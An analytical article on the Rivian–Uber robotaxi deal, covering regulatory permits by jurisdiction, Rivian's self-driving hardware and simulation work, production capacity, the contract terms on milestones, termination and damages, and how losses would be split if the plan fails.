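Rivian is broadly responsible for getting permission to use the driving system, and Uber for getting permission to run the ride service. A deployment plan can change this division where local law requires it.

| Task | Rivian | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Obtains approval to make it and enable its operation | Helps with Rivian's applications |
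| Vehicle | Meets the rules for its sale | Keeps it compliant while in service |
| Ride service | No duty in the legible text | Obtains and keeps the necessary approvals |
| Staff inside the cars | May employ them | May employ them |
| Staff monitoring the cars remotely | Not mentioned in the definition | Employs or hires them |

Rivian has to obtain licences only "to the extent" that a market's law makes them available for Level 4 vehicles. If a country had no procedure for approving driverless taxis, Rivian wouldn't break the contract by failing to get approval there, but the companies couldn't count that country's cities towards the 25.

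Most of the daily operating duties are not public, because Rivian redacted a list for each company and a third list of ten duties that Uber is to take on at later dates. The redacted duties might include charging, cleaning and repairs. The definition of a remote operator covers only people whom Uber employs or hires, directly or through another company. Uber therefore seems likely to run the control room for monitoring the taxis, although Rivian's engineers may still monitor the driving system.

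If a regulator suspends or revokes Rivian's approval in a city, both companies may suspend the affected duties there. Uber must then make commercially reasonable efforts to move the cars to other cities. The clause ties this duty to the "Uber Compliance Suspension Period", which the contract defines as the loss of Uber's own approvals, so this is probably a drafting mistake. Moving cars from San Francisco to Miami might be fairly simple, but moving them to Europe would be much harder because Rivian builds each robotaxi to the rules of the place for which Uber ordered it.

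### Permission in California and Florida

A manufacturer can sell an ordinary car in the United States without federal approval if it certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if the car doesn't meet them. Rivian could certify its robotaxi this way if the vehicle keeps the R2's steering wheel and pedals. A robotaxi without them might need an exemption, and these have long been limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. The companies haven't disclosed whether the robotaxi will have manual controls, but the first ones probably will, because the contract allows an employee on board to operate the car.

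California requires approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the vehicle and issues three kinds of permit: for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment, which means use by the public outside a test. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service and has separate pilot and deployment programmes. Under the rules it adopted in 2020, a company can charge for driverless rides only in the deployment programme. The company also needs the DMV's deployment permit and an approved passenger safety plan.

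Rivian, as the manufacturer, would normally apply for the California DMV's permit. The California Public Utilities Commission's permit would go to the company that offers the rides, which could be Uber, a fleet partner or Rivian. If Uber employs the people who monitor the cars remotely, Rivian may have to show the DMV that they are properly trained. San Francisco can't veto the service, but its airport issues its own permits.

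The process took Waymo nearly five years, from the DMV's permit for driverless testing in October 2018 to the commission's approval to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco in August 2023. Rivian has about two years until late 2028. It may not need as long as Waymo, which had to wait for the commission to create a deployment programme and also had to improve its own technology. But the commission began revising its rules in 2025, so Rivian can't be certain which requirements will apply when it is ready.

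Test mileage alone shouldn't delay Rivian much. In 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles. Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day could cover that in 25 days. Showing that the cars drove safely enough would take much longer.

Launching a robotaxi service is easier in Florida than in California. Under section 316.85 of Florida's statutes, a fully autonomous vehicle may operate without a person on board, and the driving system counts as the operator. The state doesn't require a separate driverless testing or taxi permit like California's, and cities can't add their own requirements for autonomous vehicles. The car must meet federal standards and be able to bring itself to a safe stop if its driving system fails. On a ride network, it also needs at least $1 million of liability insurance. The Miami launch date therefore depends mainly on when Rivian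 and Uber decide the car is ready.

It is unclear which permits Rivian holds, because neither the companies' announcement nor the legible text of the contracts names any. Rivian doesn't need a California DMV autonomous vehicle permit to sell its current driver assistance, because the driver stays responsible. It would need the first DMV permit to test a Level 4 system in San Francisco, even with a safety driver, and it planned to start running such cars there in late 2026. The DMV publishes a list of permit holders, so outsiders can follow Rivian's progress through the three stages. By early December, Rivian wasn't known to have announced permission for driverless testing or paid driverless rides in California.

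### Permission in Canada and Europe

The companies haven't named any Canadian or European cities. In Canada, carmakers certify their vehicles to federal standards, much as in the United States, but the provinces decide who may use the roads. Ontario created a pilot programme under which companies can apply to test automated vehicles, and later opened it to driverless cars. British Columbia banned vehicles of Level 3 and above from its public roads in April 2024. Under those rules, a launch in Toronto would have been much easier than one in Vancouver.

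In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. The authority tests the vehicle and checks the manufacturer's evidence, and its approval is valid across the EU. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 added requirements for driverless systems and limited approvals to small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission announced plans in 2025 to relax the limit. The limit alone wouldn't prevent a modest European launch, because Rivian could still supply several cities with a few hundred cars each.

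A company needs more than vehicle approval to run a robotaxi service. Germany, for example, also requires a technical supervisor who can intervene remotely and approval of the area where the car will operate. Rivian or Uber would have to meet such requirements separately under each country's laws, so launching in ten cities in ten countries would take far more work than launching in ten cities in Texas.

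The companies announced service in "Europe", which could include the United Kingdom. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for vehicle authorisation, licences for companies responsible for driverless journeys, and permits for passenger services. Local taxi authorities must consent to some of those permits. In 2025 the government planned to allow commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

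The contract requires less of Rivian in making the robotaxi suitable for Europe than the announcement might suggest. Rivian doesn't have to supply cars that can be approved in each market until after Milestone 4. Even then, unless a deployment plan requires it, Rivian doesn't have to meet rules "substantially more onerous" than those of certain reference markets, whose names it redacted. If these are American states, Rivian might be able to decline the extra work for a European city. The timing is also tight, because Rivian would have to reach Milestone 4 early enough to get European approval and launch before the end of 2031.

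### What Rivian ships and what it has announced

In the recitals of the framework agreement, which explain the background to the deal, Rivian "intends to develop" the driving system for the robotaxi. The status of each part nine months later was as follows:

| Part | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| R2 without lidar | On sale; customers began receiving it in June |
| Universal Hands-Free | On sale; the driver must supervise |
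| Point to Point | Announced for invited owners in late 2026 and more widely in 2027; the driver must supervise |
| R2 with lidar and the RAP1 chip | Announced for employees in late 2026 and customers in 2027 |
| Test cars with safety drivers in San Francisco and Miami | Planned for late 2026; start not known |
| Driverless testing | None known |
| Robotaxi on Uber's app | Planned for 2028 |

Rivian's current driver assistance, Universal Hands-Free, steers while a camera checks that the driver is watching the road, but it changes lanes only when the driver uses the turn signal. Point to Point should change lanes by itself along a planned route. *Tesla FSD vs Rivian Autonomy+ Ahead of Autonomy & AI Day* (Castillo, 2026) reports that the first version won't start from a parked position or park at the destination, both of which a robotaxi must do without a driver.

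Rivian plans to offer Point to Point first in California and Florida, where it also wants to launch the robotaxi. That might give it useful recordings from local roads. However, the public will learn little from this trial because testers have to keep its details secret, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Rivian limits point-to-point driving to invite-only testers under NDA*. Rivian selects owners who use its driver assistance heavily and have a clean recent safety record, so any results it publishes may look better than those of ordinary drivers.

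The feature has also taken longer than Rivian first indicated. The Next Web reported in March that Rivian's December 2025 roadmap had point-to-point driving arriving in early 2026, followed by driving that doesn't require the person to watch the road and then personal Level 4 cars. Rivian hadn't given firm dates for the later steps. By the end of September 2026, Rivian planned to release point-to-point driving to a limited group at the end of the year. This delay is a reason to treat the 2028 date with caution, though it doesn't prove that the robotaxi is late, because another team or newer hardware could advance faster.

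Tesla's experience shows how long the remaining work can take. Castillo calls its Full Self-Driving the best Level 2 system on sale. In early 2024, Tesla gave customers a version that relied on a single neural network, and late that year it added driving from one parking spot to another. Almost three years after the early 2024 release, customers must still supervise the latest version. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy has suggested that customer cars could drive unsupervised within its robotaxi network around the second quarter of 2027. Rivian hopes to move from its first limited Point to Point release to a driverless taxi in about two years.

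The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rivian because Tesla's system has to work for customers across a large road network, while a robotaxi can stay within a few well-tested districts. Rivian is also adding lidar, which Tesla's customer cars don't use.

### The chip and the sensors

RAP1 is the first processor Rivian has designed for autonomous driving. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes it. Two of the chips power the third-generation computer, which analyses data from 11 cameras, five radars and one lidar. Uber and Rivian say the computer can perform 1,600 trillion operations a second (1,600 TOPS), though some coverage attributes that figure to a single chip. The Next Web describes these as "sparse" operations, a count that includes calculations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. A sparse figure is typically about twice as high as a count of full calculations alone, so it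 overstates how much the computer can do with a model that doesn't allow the chip to skip calculations.

The computer can process 5 billion pixels a second. The cameras have 65 million pixels in total, so the computer could in principle process about 77 full sets of images a second. This figure doesn't measure whether the driving model interprets the images correctly.

With lidar, the car doesn't have to infer distances from camera images. Rivian's head of investor relations, Chip Newcom, put the sensor's current cost at "a few hundred dollars", according to Lambert, down from thousands or tens of thousands several years earlier. At an assumed $500 each, lidar sensors for 10,000 robotaxis would cost $5 million.

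The later arrival of the lidar version could matter more than its cost. In the March announcement, Rivian said it expected to launch the new platform in the R2 in late 2026 and called lidar data from customers' cars "essential" to progress on its driving model. Employees can supply some lidar data, but much more should come once customers get the new version in 2027. If they get it in mid-2027, Rivian will have about a year and a half of their data before a launch in late 2028.

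This hardware alone doesn't make an R2 a robotaxi. Uber and Rivian describe the two-chip computer as their "consumer platform". The Next Web reports that Rivian can link its chips for more computing power, so the robotaxi might have more than two. The companies haven't published the robotaxi's final specification.

Rivian has scheduled its second Autonomy & AI Day for 9 December 2026 in Palo Alto, California. Castillo expects Point to Point to be the main subject. A date for the first driverless tests would be more informative about the robotaxi. Lucid started its own driverless tests in November.

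### Testing in simulation

Test driving alone can't prove that Rivian's system is safe. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles vehicles travel in the United States. Robotaxis with this death rate would have a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. So Rivian would need roughly that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that its system did better than the average vehicle. A hundred test cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would take 25 years to drive that far. Developers therefore also study less serious crashes and near misses, which are more common, and test their software in simulation.

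In October 2026 Rivian bought Third Dimension AI, a British start-up with 15 employees, for an undisclosed price. Browning (2026) explains in *Rivian buys UK AI startup to develop self-driving technology* that the start-up turns real images and video into detailed 3D environments that engineers can change. For instance, they could take a recording of a cyclist crossing in front of a car and make the cyclist appear half a second later or make the road wet. The new self-driving software then has to respond to each version.

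Rivian's cars upload 400,000 driving clips a day, according to *Rivian buys startup to turn 400,000 daily clips into 3D sims* (Lambert, 2026). Most of the clips presumably show uneventful driving, so finding the few that reveal a weakness may be harder than collecting more.

Browning notes that conventional simulations can fall short of the complexity of real roads. Building them from recordings should help, but engineers still have to check that a simulated pedestrian reacts as a real one would when the car behaves differently from the one in the recording. The purchase should help Rivian find and fix mistakes faster, but it is weak evidence about how close the robotaxi is to launch, because Rivian could want better simulation at almost any stage of development.

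### Factory capacity

Building the first 10,000 robotaxis should be easier than making them drive themselves. At the third-quarter production rate that 雷 reports, the factory in Normal, Illinois, would take about seven weeks to build 10,000 vehicles of any kind. Output is still rising. Scaringe told Sriram and Roy that a second shift was expanding and that he expected more R2s in the fourth quarter. *Rivian continues to ramp with R2 even as EV market growth slows* (Weintraub, 2026) also describes production growing in a weaker market for electric cars.

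Rivian planned the expanded Normal plant for about 215,000 vehicles a year, including up to 155,000 R2s. The third-quarter rate equals 79,000 a year, or 37% of that total. If the plant reaches its planned capacity, Rivian could build the first 10,000 robotaxis in less than a month without a new factory. But it would spread them out, because Uber needs permits, depots and charging equipment before it can use the cars.

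The extra robotaxi equipment could still slow production. Rivian hasn't disclosed where it will install the equipment or how long that will take. If each car needed 20 extra hours of labour, for example, 10,000 cars would need 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 people. A carmaker could manage that, but Rivian would have to organise and test the process before the launch.

Rivian is building a second factory east of Atlanta, Georgia. When it broke ground there in September 2025, it planned to start production in 2028 and eventually to build up to 400,000 vehicles a year. The first 10,000 robotaxis don't depend on this factory, but it could matter for the 40,000 more that Uber may buy from 2030, especially if ordinary customers want most of the R2s built in Normal, Illinois, by then.

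## Who bears the loss if the plan fails

If Rivian's robotaxi never carries a paying passenger, Rivian stands to lose far more than Uber. Uber could lose the value of the shares and cars it has bought by then. As of early December 2026, it had bought $300 million of shares and no known cars. That is less than two weeks of Uber's 2025 free cash flow, which was more than $8 billion, and Uber could recover part of it by selling the shares. Under the framework agreement Rivian filed, each company bears its own costs unless they agree otherwise in writing, so Rivian has to pay for developing the car and its driving system.

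The plan could also fail only in part, and the contracts release Uber from different duties depending on what goes wrong:

| What goes wrong | What Uber still owes | What Rivian keeps | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivian misses a milestone | Later tranches, if Rivian reaches those milestones | Earlier payments, and the shares it would have issued | The consequences of missing a deadline |
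| No agreement on Phase 2 prices | Probably the 10,000 robotaxis of Phase 1 | Earlier payments, and software fees on cars already sold | Four consequences for the rest of the deal |
| A regulator stops service in a city | Payment for delivered cars, and an effort to move them elsewhere | The price of those cars | How long the suspension may last, and whether Uber may buy fewer cars |
| The framework agreement ends | Debts already due, and fees for cars that stay on its app | Earlier payments and probably its technology | Six clauses on termination, and most of the consequences |

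### A missed milestone

Uber's investment company, SMB, probably wouldn't have to pay the $250 million if Rivian missed the deadline for its next milestone, unless the two sides extended the deadline or the unpublished Exhibit A allowed some lateness.

Unlike a supplier whose customer doesn't pay, Rivian would keep what it was selling for the $250 million, about 18 million shares at the November price, and could try to sell them to someone other than SMB. The news might do more harm. A 1.3% fall in Rivian's share price would take another $250 million off the company's market value, and investors could well react more strongly than that to a failed test of the driving system.

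No legible clause requires Rivian to repay earlier tranches or cancels the later ones. Rivian's duties to Uber would also continue. The ban on selling robotaxis to Uber's competitors began at signing, and nothing in the published text makes it depend on the investment. Rivian could therefore receive no more money from Uber and still be barred from selling robotaxis to Lyft.

One badly drafted clause might make a missed milestone much more expensive for Rivian. Under the subscription agreement that Rivian filed, SMB may terminate if Rivian commits "a breach of Section 2.03" and doesn't cure it within 30 days. But Section 2.03 is a list of conditions for each payment, including that Rivian has reached the milestone, and failing to meet a condition normally just excuses the other side from performing. It isn't a breach. SMB could argue that the clause must have some effect, and that a missed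 milestone therefore lets it cancel every remaining tranche. Rivian would answer that it never promised to reach any milestone, and that the clause covers promises connected with the conditions, such as making antitrust filings. Rivian's reading seems better, since parties who set five separate deadlines probably didn't intend one missed date to cancel all the remaining payments.

### No price for the other 40,000 cars

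If the companies couldn't agree on a price for Phase 2, Rivian would keep whatever SMB had already paid, including the tranche for the milestone that started the price talks. It would also still collect software fees on the cars it had sold, because the fee schedule covers each car for life.

Rivian's loss would come from spreading its development costs over fewer cars. Suppose it spent $500 million on work used only for the robotaxi. That is $10,000 a car if Uber buys 50,000. If Uber stops at 10,000, it is $50,000 a car, more than the planned starting price of an ordinary R2. Rivian can limit this loss by sharing as much of the design as possible with its consumer cars, and by waiting for an agreed price before it adds robotaxi capacity.

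Uber would lose its supply of new Rivians around 2030, perhaps after it had built depots and trained staff for them. The harm would depend on the alternatives. Uber could switch its orders if several good robotaxis were on the market. If Rivian's were one of only two or three that worked, Uber would probably have agreed to the price.

The four redacted consequences could change how the loss is split between the two companies. They might end Uber's exclusivity early, which would let Rivian look for other buyers, or reduce the number of Phase 1 cars that Uber still had to buy.

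### A regulator stops the service

If a regulator suspended the robotaxi service in San Francisco, that would not by itself block Uber's investment. SMB may refuse a payment, or terminate the subscription agreement, if a government order prohibits the share purchase itself. A suspension order wouldn't prohibit the purchase, but it could delay a tranche indirectly, because Rivian must be complying with the law in all material respects on the day of payment. If California suspended the service because Rivian had concealed crash data, for example, SMB could withhold the money until Rivian corrected the violation.

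A suspension does not extend the ten-year contract. If one lasted two years, the contract would still expire in March 2036, and Rivian would have two fewer years to earn fees there.

Uber bears most of the cost of cars it already owns. If it had bought 300 robotaxis for the city at $60,000 each and they lost a quarter of their value during a year off the road, it would lose $4.5 million. It might also owe Rivian software fees for cars it wasn't allowed to use, because the right to suspend duties when Rivian loses its approval covers only duties in the city's deployment plan, and the fee schedule is attached to the framework agreement. At a hypothetical $500 per car per month, those fees would add $1.8 million. Uber would presumably try to settle this in the deployment plan before buying the cars.

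If the cars were at fault, Uber could try to recover its loss from Rivian, which has warranted that each vehicle will match its design and performance specifications on delivery. The warranty would help Uber less if the law changed or a regulator decided that the agreed specifications weren't strict enough.

A serious crash could also bring claims from injured people. Each company has promised to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Rivian redacted the terms that specify which claims each company covers and how they would share a claim involving both.

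A suspension in one city can also end a programme. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country within days, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. General Motors owned most of Cruise and bore most of the loss. In a similar collapse, Uber would bear the loss on its Rivian shares and idle cars, and Rivian would bear the rest.

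### How the framework agreement can end

Either company may end the ten-year framework agreement early if the other commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within 90 days of written notice. The period can be shorter in an emergency. A deployment plan has its own 90-day rule, so a breach in Miami could end the Miami service without ending the rest of the partnership.

Some events allow immediate termination, including insolvency, failure to pay debts, breaches of the promises on corruption and sanctions, and the sale of a substantial part of the assets that the partnership depends on. The condition on asset sales could restrict Rivian more than it seems to. Rivian has already spun off two projects, Also and Mind Robotics, as separate companies. If it did the same with its self-driving unit without first getting Uber's consent, Uber might be able to terminate the agreement.

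If Rivian filed for bankruptcy, Uber might not be able to end the framework agreement at once, despite what the contract implies. American bankruptcy law generally overrides clauses that end a contract because one side has filed. The law makes an exception for contracts to issue the bankrupt company's own securities, which should cover the subscription agreement. SMB wouldn't have to buy more shares anyway, because Rivian has to be solvent at each closing. The shares SMB already held would probably be worth little or nothing, since shareholders are paid after creditors.

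Uber would also struggle to keep its cars running. If Rivian rejected the contract in bankruptcy, Uber could probably keep using the version of the driving software that existed when Rivian filed, as long as it kept paying for the licence. But Rivian would no longer have to update the software, and a driverless car can't run for long on software that nobody maintains. Uber would therefore need a buyer for Rivian's self-driving business to take over the maintenance.

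Rivian's Form 8-K says either company may also terminate if a direct competitor gains control of the other. Uber could leave if Lyft bought Rivian, for example, and Rivian presumably could if Tesla bought Uber. Volkswagen is already a large shareholder in Rivian and mainly makes cars, so a Volkswagen takeover of Rivian would probably not count. However, the redacted half of the definition of a competitor might cover Volkswagen's robotaxi business.

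After termination, each company still owes what was already due, and Uber may keep running the cars it has bought. Rivian would probably keep its driving system. It redacted the clauses on ownership, but the companies wrote that they don't expect to create any technology jointly. It is less clear whether Rivian could sell to Lyft, because the exclusivity terms in Section 3.10 may survive termination. The agreement lists the surviving sections in numerical order, and an entry between Section 1 and Section 6.5 is redacted.

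### The link between the partnership and the money

Once the framework agreement ends, Rivian or SMB may cancel the tranches that SMB hasn't paid. A company that is entitled to terminate the vehicle production agreement may also terminate the framework agreement. If Rivian delivered robotaxis that fell well short of the specifications and didn't fix them in 90 days, Uber could therefore end both agreements, and SMB could then cancel the unpaid tranches.

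The link works in Uber's favour even when Uber is at fault. If Uber refused to buy cars it had to buy, and Rivian terminated the framework agreement because of that breach, SMB could cancel the remaining tranches. The companies evidently considered fault elsewhere, since a party that causes a court order against the share purchase can't terminate because of it, but they put no such limit on SMB's right to cancel. Terminating would therefore put up to $950 million of future investment in Rivian at risk, so Rivian would often do better to leave the agreement in force and only claim damages for the cars.

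If only the subscription agreement ended, Rivian would still have to honour Uber's exclusivity, unless one of the six redacted termination clauses releases it.

### Arbitration and the limit on damages

Rivian has a stronger remedy if a tranche goes unpaid than if the guaranteed vehicle purchases aren't made. The subscription agreement lets Rivian seek an order requiring SMB to pay. The legible text of the framework agreement has no such provision for the purchase guarantees, so Rivian would probably be limited to damages.

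Under California's Commercial Code, a seller's damages usually start from the difference between the contract price and the market price. For example, if Uber refused 5,000 robotaxis at $60,000 each when similar cars sold for $50,000, the difference would be $50 million. Rivian would also lose software fees, which at $500 per car per month for five years would come to $150 million. Rivian would want to claim both, but the framework agreement excludes some kinds of loss, and Rivian redacted which ones. Contracts like this one often exclude lost profits.

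The agreement also limits the total that either company can recover under the framework, production and purchase contracts together, but Rivian redacted that amount too. If the limit were $100 million, Rivian would get at most half of its $200 million. Uber could then leave by paying $100 million, which would make the purchase guarantee closer to an option with a cancellation fee. The agreement seems to exempt payment obligations from the limit in part, and Rivian might argue that this covers the duty to order cars. But that duty may not count as a payment obligation until Rivian has delivered the cars.

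At least one exception to the limit favours Uber. The limit does not apply if Rivian breaks certain redacted promises and the breaches together would seriously harm Uber. None of the readable exceptions covers similar harm to Rivian.

Both agreements send disputes to confidential arbitration in San Francisco. Before arbitration, a dispute over cars goes to the two programme managers, then to the steering committee and then to senior executives. A dispute over shares can go to the chief executives within days. California law governs the car agreement, and Delaware law governs the share agreement. If Uber and Rivian disagreed about whether a robotaxi drove well enough, they might have to argue the same facts in two arbitrations.

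Courts have a small role. Under the framework agreement, either company may ask a judge to preserve the status quo during arbitration, so Rivian could try to stop Uber from removing its cars from the app. The subscription agreement allows court orders only to protect intellectual property and confidential information.

### Rivian's finances and the 2027 target

In March, Rivian withdrew its target of positive adjusted EBITDA in 2027. Adjusted EBITDA leaves out interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and certain other costs, such as employees' share awards and restructuring. It is meant to show whether the everyday business covers its own costs, but it excludes capital spending. In the first nine months of 2026, according to 雷, Rivian's adjusted EBITDA was minus $1.29 billion, while its free cash flow was minus $3.05 billion.

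When SMB buys Rivian shares, the cash goes onto Rivian's balance sheet and isn't counted as revenue, but when Rivian spends that cash on engineers, the expense reduces adjusted EBITDA. Spending Uber's $300 million on autonomy therefore lowers adjusted EBITDA even if the money covers all of the extra work. So Rivian's explanation, higher research spending on autonomy, doesn't by itself mean that the Uber deal costs more than it brings in.

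The withdrawal still matters because it means Rivian will depend on outside money for longer. Rivian expects an adjusted EBITDA loss of $1.75 billion to $1.85 billion for 2026. That implies a loss of $464 million to $564 million in the fourth quarter, up from $435 million in the third. dpa-AFX's *Rivian Q3 Net Loss Narrows As Revenue Jumps 38%* (2026) reports that the third-quarter net loss was smaller than a year earlier.

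Rivian had $6.1 billion available at the end of September, including unused credit, and expected another $1 billion in October from a ten-year Volkswagen loan. If Rivian kept using cash at the third-quarter rate of $1.12 billion, this would last until about April 2028. At the average rate for the first nine months, it would last until about the end of June 2028. Rivian plans to launch the robotaxi in late 2028, and all of Uber's remaining $950 million would add less than three months. This estimate is crude because it assumes no further fundraising and leaves out the federal loan for the factory in Georgia, and Rivian should use less cash as it builds more R2s. But it suggests that Rivian needs the R2 to rescue its finances before the robotaxi launches.

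Rivian can still raise money without Uber. In July 2026 it sold 75 million shares to the public. Its cash and short-term investments rose from $5.31 billion to $5.5 billion over the third quarter, even though it used $1.12 billion. About $1.3 billion must therefore have come from elsewhere, probably mostly from the share sale. Investors seem to have put roughly as much into Rivian in one month as Uber may invest over five years, without asking for exclusivity or milestones.

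Analysts' first reactions were favourable. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes market news, listed Stifel, Morgan Stanley and BNP Paribas among those who thought the partnership would help Rivian's self-driving plans. It also compared Rivian's $6 billion of cash at the end of 2025 with Tesla's $44 billion and the $16 billion that Waymo had just raised. *EV Notes* (2026), from the trade magazine IndustryWeek, also called the deal a big boost for Rivian's work on autonomy. These are judgements about strategy, and the analysts presumably had the same redacted contracts as everyone else, so their approval is weak evidence of who would pay if the plan failed.

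### Volkswagen, Lucid and Nuro

Both companies have made staged deals before:

| Deal | Money | What the investor gets besides shares | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Rivian | Up to $1.25 billion, of which $300 million is known to be paid | Robotaxis and exclusivity | No driverless tests known |
| Volkswagen and Rivian | Several payments, including $1 billion in April 2026 | Software and electronics for its own cars | First Volkswagen with the technology due in 2027 |
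| Uber and Lucid | $300 million in 2025 and a larger stake since | 35,000 vehicles, up from 20,000 | Driverless tests in San Francisco since November |
| Uber and Nuro | $500 million | The driving system for Lucid's vehicles | The same tests |

Volkswagen's $1 billion payment is the closest precedent for Uber's later tranches. Volkswagen also paid a 30-day average share price, and the payment shows that Rivian can meet a technical milestone and that a large partner then pays. In June 2025, Volkswagen paid 33% above the 30-day average for an earlier $1 billion of shares, a premium that Uber does not pay.

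The comparison is weaker on the test itself. Rivian describes a cold-weather trial of the car's electronic architecture, which should be easier to judge than whether a car drives safely by itself. Volkswagen also co-owns the joint venture that ran the trial, so its staff could see the results as they came in. It needs the technology for cars it plans to sell, so refusing to pay over a minor shortfall would have endangered its own models, whereas Uber can turn to Waymo or Lucid.

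A milestone payment, whether from Volkswagen or Uber, shows only that a product passed one test on one day. Volkswagen's payment didn't settle every doubt about Rivian's work. In October Scaringe had to respond to reports that Volkswagen was struggling to fit Rivian's software into its vehicles. He told Sriram and Roy that the reports were "noisy" and the relationship "very positive".

Uber has put more money into Lucid and Nuro as their work advanced, so it doesn't seem to use staged deals mainly as a low-cost way to delay a larger commitment. It has increased both its order from Lucid and its stake in the company since their first agreement. Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* (2026) put Uber's investment in Nuro at $500 million in June. Nuro had announced in 2025 that part of Uber's money depended on development and commercial milestones, much as Uber's investment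 in Rivian does.

Rivian can't count on the same treatment, because it has to succeed at making both the car and its self-driving software, while Lucid and Nuro divide that work. Nuro had been testing driverless vehicles on public roads for years before Uber invested, and Lucid had a finished car on sale. Lucid's car might also have worked with another company's software if Nuro's had fallen short. Uber has no use for Rivian's robotaxi unless Rivian's own software works well enough, because nothing in the public contract lets Uber ask Rivian to install another company's system.

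Lucid also shows that Uber's support doesn't make a carmaker financially secure. IndustryWeek reported in March 2026 that Lucid was cutting jobs in the United States. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund is Lucid's majority owner. Rivian has no comparable majority owner, so the risk to Uber from a carmaker's insolvency may be greater with Rivian.

Rivian's production agreement binds only its subsidiary, Rivian, LLC. The parent company joined the framework agreement just for the definitions and general provisions, so if Rivian, LLC couldn't pay damages, Uber might have no claim against the parent. Rivian could bring a claim against Uber Technologies directly, because Uber Technologies signed both contracts in its own name. In Lucid's case, the listed parent company, Lucid Group, signed the *Vehicle Production Agreement* (2025) with Uber itself.

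### Who got the better terms

Mathews thinks Uber designed its recent robotaxi deals to limit its risk, and the staged payments and conditional purchases largely support this view. Uber's main concession was the first $300 million, which didn't depend on the robotaxi's progress.

The deal arguably gave Rivian capital, a customer and credibility. The capital is the least impressive of these, because Rivian seems to have raised about as much from its July share sale. Credibility is hard to measure. Rivian's shares rose 10% on the morning of the announcement, but by November they traded below their average price from before the deal. Many other things affected the price in those eight months, so this doesn't prove that the effect wore off.

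Uber is worth more to Rivian as a customer than as an investor. Rivian has no ride-hailing app, so it would have to build one or sell to a company that has one, and Uber's is the largest in the United States. Uber's promise to buy 10,000 cars, though heavily conditional, gives Rivian's engineers a definite product to design and gives other fleet owners a reason to take the car seriously once the exclusivity ends.

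Under the published terms, Uber is better protected than Rivian if the plan fails. Whether Rivian made a bad bargain depends on what it would have spent without Uber. Rivian presented its own chip and a plan for personal Level 4 cars in December 2025, three months before it signed the deal. If it would have developed the driving system at the same pace anyway, Uber's money and orders reduce a risk Rivian was already taking, in return for exclusivity. But Rivian gave up its profit target because it was speeding up that work, so some of the spending is probably new, though Rivian hasn't disclosed how much.
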